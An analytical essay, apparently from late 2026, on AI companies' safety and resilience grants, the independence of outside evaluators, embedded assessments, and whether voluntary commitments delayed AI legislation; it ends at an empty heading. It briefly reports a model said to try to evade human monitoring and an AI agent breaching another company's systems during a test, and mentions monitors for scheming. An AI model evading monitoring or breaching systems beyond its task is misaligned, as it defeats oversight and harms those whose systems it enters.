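The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI was then turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The foundation set no deadline for the pledge. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Some of that was for community programmes outside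 the pledge, but even if all of it had counted, fulfilling the pledge at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. But the foundation was just starting out, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also planned to expand its capacity as a funder.

In June, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its work would begin in four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and understanding how AI affects young people. He named no recipients and promised details soon. On 1 October, his essay was still the latest item about resilience on the foundation's home page. When the foundation's health staff announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, they described some of the projects in the same article (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

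The foundation's tax filing for 2025 became public in December 2026, when the New York Times obtained it. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. Nearly all of the $41 million must have come from its People-First AI Fund, since OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) puts that fund's first round at $40.5 million for 208 community organisations. So by the end of 2025, two months after the $25 billion pledge, the foundation had paid out almost nothing for resilience.

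Its giving has sped up since then. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. If approving a grant counts as investing, the foundation met its March target early. But the total covers all of its programmes, so we can't tell from it how much of the $130 million has reached people working on resilience.

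### Comparing the grants with OpenAI's revenue and shares

OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $137 million a day, slightly more than the resilience grants.

The OpenAI Foundation, not the company, pays for those grants, and nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It isn't legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion. It also has a practical excuse for spending less, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

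If a new law cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, nearly 13 times its resilience grants. A director could then sincerely oppose the law because it would leave less money for curing diseases. That argument would be weaker if the foundation sold some of its shares and invested the money elsewhere. The $25 billion pledge looks fairly safe, because the holdings could lose 85 per cent of their value and still cover it, although selling that many shares quickly would probably push the price down further.

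The foundation's directors also have the final say over the company. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined its board. He may make the board more willing to fund research that could embarrass OpenAI, but one new director cannot remove the conflict of interest.

### Gifts of computing and model access

Several of the largest commitments are in kind rather than in cash. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share consists of credits, access and support. OpenAI's biggest offer to cyber defenders, which The Straits Times (2026) described in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI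 safety scrutiny*, takes a similar form.

| Commitment | Announced value | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits, plus model access |
| Anthropic, UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised security tools, training and technical support |
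| Nvidia, UK AI safety research | $250 million | Computing power |
| OpenAI, 14 policy grants | Up to $2 million | $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits |

Credits usually cost the giver less than their face value, and they may be worth less to the recipient too. In an invented example, a company might spend £30 million providing credits with a list price of £100 million. A laboratory given £100 million in cash instead might spend only £40 million of it on that company's models and the rest on staff and equipment, so it would gladly exchange the credits for £50 million in cash. Access to a restricted model that nobody can buy, by contrast, can be worth more to the recipient than its stated value.

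Subsidies are even harder to value. If a water company pays half price for a $100,000 security tool, OpenAI has given it $50,000. To interpret the $1 billion total, readers need to know whether it counts the $50,000 subsidy or the tool's full price.

OpenAI announced Daybreak on 3 September, the same day as Astra, a new model that the company said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring. In July, one of OpenAI's AI agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI thus had obvious reasons to want good publicity that week, but a small water utility with no security staff could still benefit from the help.

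The companies may gain influence as well as customers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the rules for AI-designed medicines. Among the lab's partners, OpenAI has a life sciences model and Google DeepMind may offer the lab specialised science models. The government plans to run the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It would help if the committee published any financial ties to the companies before advising on those rules.

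### Disease detection, DNA screening and software repair

The foundation's funding includes $17.2 million for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, to expand a system for detecting outbreaks early. The system reads the DNA and RNA in wastewater and nasal swabs without targeting sequences chosen in advance, so it could detect an engineered virus that a test for known diseases would miss.

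Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, lists an earlier grant of $3.43 million to SecureBio's sequencing project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory. It might have given the same amount again if OpenAI's foundation had not funded the work. In that case, about 80 per cent of the new money would be funding that SecureBio would not otherwise have received. The share would be lower if Coefficient Giving had been prepared to pay for the expansion itself.

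The OpenAI Foundation has little reason to fear the results, because an alarm about a new virus would reflect badly on OpenAI only if investigators found that someone had used its models to make the virus. Outsiders could also test the system by adding harmless genetic sequences to sewage and timing the alarm. The grant is too recent for anyone to have measured how much earlier it lets officials detect an outbreak.

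OpenAI itself supports similar work through a programme it announced in May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The Decoder reports that the company covers the cost of access to its life-sciences model for vetted developers of early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. SecureDNA and Fourth Eon are using the model for DNA screening. Other early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre that could presumably have paid. Small teams and non-profits can also apply, and they are more likely to gain access they could not otherwise have afforded.

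The British lab has delivered nothing yet, and the government had not named a director, a site or a starting date when it announced the lab. The lab is a counterexample to the fear that company money crowds out public funding, since ministers committed £100 million of new public money alongside the companies' offer. They also set aside £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The companies' offer may have helped to persuade ministers, or they may have settled on the sum beforehand.

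Daybreak's first beneficiaries are American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits. Many resemble the poorly funded defenders Zaremba wants to help. The programme could make a town much safer if it had no plans to check its software, but a bank that would have bought OpenAI's tools anyway gets only a discount. To measure the programme's value, OpenAI would have to report how many serious flaws its users repaired and how many would otherwise have remained, because the number of organisations that signed up would be a poor measure of either.

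### Research on AI models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund that pays outside researchers. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on biological and computer security, AI agents and AI-generated media. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, is building monitors that look for signs of scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) without access to the model's inner workings. Faculty AI is automating red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for biological risks.

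Some of these projects could produce tools that a developer can install and advertise, such as a good monitor. But a red-teaming study might find that a model on sale gives dangerous help to an amateur biologist, which could bring demands for restrictions. The researchers' right to publish therefore matters more for red-teaming studies than for work on tools.

Other donors also pay for research that could embarrass AI developers. *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, an announcement from the University of Virginia School of Data Science, describes a project on whether models' scores in biology tests reflect what people can do with them in a real laboratory. The results could help developers by showing that high scores exaggerate the danger, or hurt them by showing that modest scores conceal it. Since at least one outside donor is willing to fund such a study,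 AI companies cannot assume that every project they support would otherwise have gone unfunded.

OpenAI pledged a smaller gift in direct response to bad publicity. In October 2026 it released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". OpenAI's $5 million is part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

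OpenAI's reputational motive is obvious, but the gift has a sensible purpose. It pays for some of the large amount of checking that OpenAI had given other people to do. The checkers could also embarrass the company by finding errors, and it had already withdrawn three of the manuscripts. Without the complaints, OpenAI might have left universities to pay for all of the checking.

### Research on harm to users

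OpenAI has announced much smaller sums for research on whether its products hurt people. In December 2025, it invited proposals for $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the company faced several lawsuits at the time alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions in people with no history of mental illness.

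This is less than half of what OpenAI later promised the mathematicians. Findings on this subject could also do the company the most damage, because a plaintiff's lawyer could read them out in court. If a well-designed study found that long conversations with a chatbot made delusions worse, OpenAI might have to redesign its most popular product. The small sum alone doesn't show that OpenAI wants to avoid the answer, since interviews and surveys cost less than a disease-monitoring network and public health agencies can fund them too. But giving independent researchers secure access to OpenAI's conversation records, with users' permission, might be more valuable than another $2 million.

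The foundation's resilience programme may eventually spend more on this. Zaremba wrote that the programme would start with independent research on where AI helps young people develop and where it puts them at risk, and that the findings should guide safety standards for any AI product. He didn't say how much of the $130 million would go to this research. A large grant to researchers OpenAI had no part in choosing would be good evidence that the foundation is willing to pay for unwelcome findings.

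Far more money has gone to community organisations, most of which do not study AI. The People-First AI Fund has committed $100 million in two rounds, nearly as much as the resilience grants. For example, the Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. It proposed to explore an app that would record rehearsals and mark the conductor's comments. That may well be a good use of the money, but it is not protection from AI.

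Such grants can bring a lot of goodwill. The recipients of the second round alone are in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation, though a spread that wide would be normal for a national charity. Outside advisers reviewed the first round's applications, but the board made the final decisions. Because the foundation publishes the recipients' names, economists could test whether its grants follow the committee seats of members of Congress, as Bertrand and colleagues did for older companies, but nobody appears to have done so yet.

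### Policy research

In August 2026 OpenAI awarded grants to 14 policy projects, listed in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). More than 400 people and organisations had responded to its call for proposals. The projects receive an average of about $71,000 each in cash and last six months. OpenAI expects to report the results in 2027.

Nine of the projects are about the economy. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, will study how AI could shift income from wages to profits and which taxes would still work. The Progressive Policy Institute will design insurance that pays out when a whole occupation declines. The Abundance Institute will compare how American states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres.

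The other five concern resilience. The Institute for Security and Technology will propose warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and criteria for when companies and governments should respond. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether laws allow countries to share information about AI and biological risks. Hayley Severance, who works there, told Scientific American that the problem exists between laboratories as well as between countries.

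Some of these projects could produce findings that hurt OpenAI's interests. The Tax Foundation might recommend higher taxes on AI profits, for instance, and a strict set of warning signs could lead officials to halt an experiment. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of questions, as it was in much industry-funded research on food and alcohol. OpenAI asked applicants to test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April. Two projects, one in Brussels and one in Brazil, will examine a "Right to AI", which would presumably also give AI companies more customers. None of the 14 summaries describes a plan to design a licence for training powerful models or to make developers pay for damage.

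OpenAI could reasonably reply that others are already working on those subjects and that it supports targeted regulation. The rejected proposals would be better evidence of its preferences, but the company has published only the winners. The omission of liability rules would suggest a preference if 40 applicants had offered to design them and OpenAI had chosen none, but it would mean little if nobody had offered.

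These grants probably displace little, because established think tanks have other donors and $71,000 pays for only a few months of a researcher's time. For the same reason, many of the institutions would have carried on without the money, perhaps studying something else.

### The donors behind independent evaluators

Many organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour take money from charities rather than AI companies. But some of those charities will probably depend more on AI wealth over time. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure is a modelled projection and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

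Coefficient Giving has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety research group. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them.

In a related criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social media researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, are meaningfully independent. The forum had published an open letter asking AI companies to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies much as government inspectors work at nuclear plants. The letter said that these evaluators should be meaningfully independent.

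Bak-Coleman describes how investors in AI companies also fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI catastrophes. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to be a policy adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at a charity linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell paid for the bodies that judged oil companies.

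Bak-Coleman applies a test from the conflict-of-interest policy of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR tells its staff to write down any conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many outsiders would trust it less. He expects evaluators to reply that some investors have moved their AI shares into charitable funds and that former company employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the overall structure, whatever any one person did.

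Moving shares into a charity solves part of the problem, because the donor no longer gets richer when the company does. The charity still has more to give when AI shares rise, but the direct financial pressure on any one evaluator to soften a report is probably small. If a charity held 30 per cent of its assets in AI shares and a damning report lowered their price by 5 per cent, the charity would lose 1.5 per cent of its assets. If it then cut all its grants by the same proportion, an evaluator with a $10 million grant would lose $150,000.

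A more serious worry is that a few like-minded donors can decide which evaluators grow, as drug companies did with heart researchers, even if the donors never comment on a result. These donors' views might not favour the AI companies, though. People who fear an AI catastrophe have reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities, and perhaps less reason to study lonely chatbot users. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", would presumably object to that emphasis too. His evidence shows close ties, but he identifies no assessment that those ties made too lenient.

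Some evaluators have published work that was unwelcome to the companies. METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, which led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outside testers have also publicly reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and changes followed. These examples are reassuring, though people outside the companies cannot know what evaluators chose to leave out.

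Some evaluators are tied to the industry more directly than through charities. Apollo Research has a grant from the developers' AI Safety Fund. SecureBio runs its early warning system and also assesses the biological risks of AI models, including OpenAI's. It says it made clear that its OpenAI Foundation grant would not influence what it says about any company's models, and that the foundation fully agrees. However, the discussions that led to the grant began before Zaremba moved from OpenAI to the foundation, so the company and its foundation were less separate in practice than they are formally.

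SecureBio's assurance is more than many grantees offer, but its staff may still worry about the next grant. An outsider could check for bias by comparing its assessments of OpenAI's models with those of competitors' models, before and after the grant. Harsher assessments of competitors' models would not prove bias, since those models might be more dangerous, but a sudden change in the difference would be worth explaining. It would be safer still for SecureBio to let another organisation assess OpenAI's models while the grant lasts, though those assessments would lose some scarce expertise.

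### What embedded evaluators can see

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI began its first embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, publication and disputes. These protocols address some of Bak-Coleman's concerns about staff moving between companies and evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators in September that they would have access like that of employees.

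Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

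A restriction like this can hide a problem without anyone lying. If ten people in a company of 1,000 know about a fault, and assessors can talk to 20 employees picked at random, they have about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20, it could lower that chance, deliberately or not. Letting all 1,000 employees contact the assessors privately would do more to reveal the fault than changing who pays the assessors.

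OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to respond to things they learn informally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of credible organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but said the scheme fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI has presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which also calls for outside audits.

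Even an evaluator funded by an unconnected source would be less independent if OpenAI decided which staff, systems and records it could examine. R.J. Reynolds had similar but greater control over the second-hand smoke study.

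## Whether voluntary AI commitments have delayed binding rules

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way to keep the White House Accord, which it and five other companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and critics fear that such promises make a binding law less likely, weaker or later. American developers made similar promises in 2023, so we can check this concern against more than three years of evidence.

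### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

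Three months later President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The promises therefore did not stop the administration from making a binding rule. But the next president could cancel the order without Congress, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, so some may have protected their weights better than their scores suggest. Still, a legislator who assumed in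 2023 that the commitments would work like a law would have had little way of checking whether they did.

Congress passed no general law on frontier models in those years. The promises may have satisfied legislators, or legislators may never have been close to agreeing. The events of September 2026 are more useful evidence because reporters recorded what legislators were doing before the companies signed.

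### What the companies signed in 2026

On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

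| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
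| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

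Each company sets its own minimum standards, which could give the auditors little to enforce. Suppose one company's standard is to investigate every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, and another's is to investigate only successful attempts. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies meet their standards.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the accord says that making its steps legally compulsory might eventually be sensible. It names no date or event that would lead to that. In Glachant's model, a company keeps to a voluntary agreement only if the regulator can notice a breach and then obtain a law. Auditors might help the regulator notice breaches, but a vague reference to future laws is a weak threat.

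Supporters of the accord disagreed about its purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted this to mean that Sacks considered the matter settled. The accord will substitute for a law if most officials agree with Sacks, but it could become the first draft of one if they agree with Amodei.

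### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

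Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

According to Roll Call, Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. He did not argue that the companies' promises had made the bill unnecessary, so his stated reasons do not show that the accord killed it. He said he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

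The next day Cruz blocked another bill, from his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). None of the accord's four layers deals with deepfakes, so the accord probably doesn't explain his objection. Cruz and Blackburn had been arguing about AI regulation for more than a year.

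Warner said he would keep pushing his bill, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### Was Congress about to act?

If the accord delayed a law, we would expect to find a bill that was making progress until the companies signed. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating the bill that looked most likely to pass in 2026. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September the talks were already in trouble over how far the law should go. Early on 29 September, before the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Both senators said there would be no committee action before the November election.

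Legislators could have eased off because they expected the companies to offer something. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. But the disagreements Gold described were public four days earlier.

Many Republicans had opposed a law for longer. In mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to pass, and Trump was calling the alarm about AI a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In March the White House had sent Congress its own outline for AI legislation, which exposed disagreements among Republicans and left Congress with "no roadmap" for passing anything (Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, 2026). Even before the autumn, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described an agreement as hard to imagine.

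The best evidence for the delay claim is what Johnson said after the White House lunch. He praised the industry's statement of principles and its "layers of internal and external review", but did not describe a law he would support. Critics expect officials to use voluntary promises this way. Yet two weeks earlier, before the accord, Johnson had said that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", so the accord gave him a better argument for a view he already held. It may have done more to reassure undecided legislators, but nobody appears to have surveyed them.

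Some other legislators responded to voluntary safety work by calling for legal requirements. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he was glad that the administration was already testing some models informally and wanted a law to make sure the testing continued. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. Hawley published an article calling for compulsory testing on the day the companies signed the accord. But Senator Thom Tillis thought that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress could then "codify some of" the results.

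This suggests that the accord had little effect on the September 2026 bills. It could matter more later, because senators had talked about returning to AI legislation after the election, and opponents can now ask them to wait for the auditors.

Even a small effect on the chance of legislation could be expensive. Suppose Congress had a 10 per cent chance of passing a law worth $2 billion a year soon after the election, and would otherwise take two more years. If the accord cut that chance to 5 per cent, the expected delay would be a tenth of a year, which would cost $200 million. The accord would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile.

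### Competition with China

Some opponents of AI regulation say it would let China overtake the United States. Supporters of blocking state AI laws made this argument in 2025, as did Cruz and Johnson in September 2026. If this concern is what holds Congress back, we would expect its members to resist anything that slows AI development but object less to rules that cause little delay.

The argument fits their opposition to a pause better than their opposition to Warner's bill. A developer could let the board examine a model during the 45 days before release while finishing its own tests, so the rule might cause little delay. Johnson also said that if companies wanted to slow down, they should. Someone worried only about losing to China ought to dislike a voluntary slowdown as much as a compulsory one. Johnson may think companies would quickly speed up again if China got close, whereas a law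 would be hard to repeal. But his comment suggests he also objects to government control itself.

Concern about China may well explain why some legislators refuse to regulate, but it cannot explain why they disagree about overriding state laws. A national law could replace the states' rules whether it was strict or weak.

### Political spending by AI interests

AI companies' executives and investors also try to influence Congress through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

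Most of the money came from two networks with different goals. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, more than three quarters of the OpenAI Foundation's planned resilience grants. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million in 2025.

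The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money is not spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept a prominent opponent out of Congress without getting an industry ally nominated.

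The spending was no more successful in November. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results are a poor measure of this money's influence on legislation, though. Sledge describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of building up a huge fund to punish candidates who want regulation. A senator who drops a bill to avoid being targeted will not appear in any spending record. But the threat may be weakening. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future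 AI Super PAC*, 2026). A rival super PAC that favours tougher regulation paid for the poll.

Congress was no more willing to act before August 2025, when Leading the Future started. This suggests that money was not the main obstacle, although companies had other ways to lobby. Spending on both sides also makes it hard to treat the industry as a single opponent of regulation. At most, the super PACs seem to have reinforced an existing deadlock.

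### State laws and federal preemption

American states can make their own AI rules unless a national law overrides them (federal preemption). Preemption can itself be a way to forestall regulation if Congress removes the states' rules and puts little in their place.

In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, then offered to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and musicians. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop the ban. AI companies had made their voluntary commitments in 2023, almost two years earlier. If those commitments had convinced senators that the companies needed no regulation, the ban should have been much easier to pass.

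Senate support for the ban was stronger than the vote suggests. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the provision had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier, and that Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn had argued that Congress kept failing to pass technology laws while the states succeeded. Brown and O'Brien also report that most Republican governors opposed the ban. Many of the 99 senators may have been defending their states' powers, or children's safety, without having any view on how to test frontier models.

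California and New York then passed their own rules without waiting to see whether the voluntary promises would be enough. California enacted a law in September 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote.

The California law also supports the idea that voluntary action can help bring about regulation. Leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety plans, and the law made such plans compulsory. A year before the law passed, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. This pattern fits the survey experiments if promises build support for equally strict laws and weaken support for stricter ones. But two bills are weak evidence, and Newsom said he vetoed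 the stricter one because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

The European Union's AI Act is further evidence that binding rules can follow voluntary promises. It became law in 2024 and has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It is weaker evidence than the state laws, because the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, long before the companies made their promises in Washington.

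These state laws have made a federal law harder to agree on. Cruz wants a national standard to replace the state rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposes replacing them with a weak one. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and override state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates dislike the bill because it would override state laws.

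Their concern is reasonable because a new law can leave the public with less protection. Suppose the state laws prevent $300 million of harm a year, and a federal law that replaces them for three years would prevent only $200 million a year. The public would be $300 million worse off over the three years, so delaying the federal law would be a benefit. Delay would be harmful if the federal law were stronger than the state laws it replaced.

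Leading the Future's donors would gain from a weak national law that overrode the states. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the purpose of the group's spending as blocking state rules and punishing legislators who promote them. A developer that calls for "federal regulation" may therefore want either more or less protection for the public, so it matters which state laws the federal law would override.

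### Developers that ask for regulation

In September 2026, technology executives were calling for AI regulation while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Companies would not normally ask for more regulation if they were using voluntary promises to avoid it.

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. These proposals go well beyond the accord he had signed. Anthropic is asking for such a law and supporting candidates who agree, so it seems unlikely that it signed the accord to prevent one.

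According to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He suspects that big developers want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 10 per cent. In Denicolò's model, companies that do more than the law requires have the same reason to want stricter rules.

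Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption does less to help a company just above the limit, and it would not stop the largest developers from influencing what counts as an acceptable test.

The capture and delay charges are hard to combine, because a company that wants a rule to burden its competitors would not want to delay that rule. But it could support one bill that it can easily comply with while trying to delay or block another that would hurt it. Its general statements in favour of regulation are therefore weak evidence of its motives. Its position on a particular bill, such as Warner's, would be stronger evidence, especially if part of the bill would be expensive for the company.

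The industry is also divided. Altman told Cruz in 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules, and OpenAI's president funds a network that wants to override them. Anthropic supports the opposing network. Both companies signed the same accord, so signing it does not show what a developer wants Congress to do next.

### Promises about conduct and grants for defences

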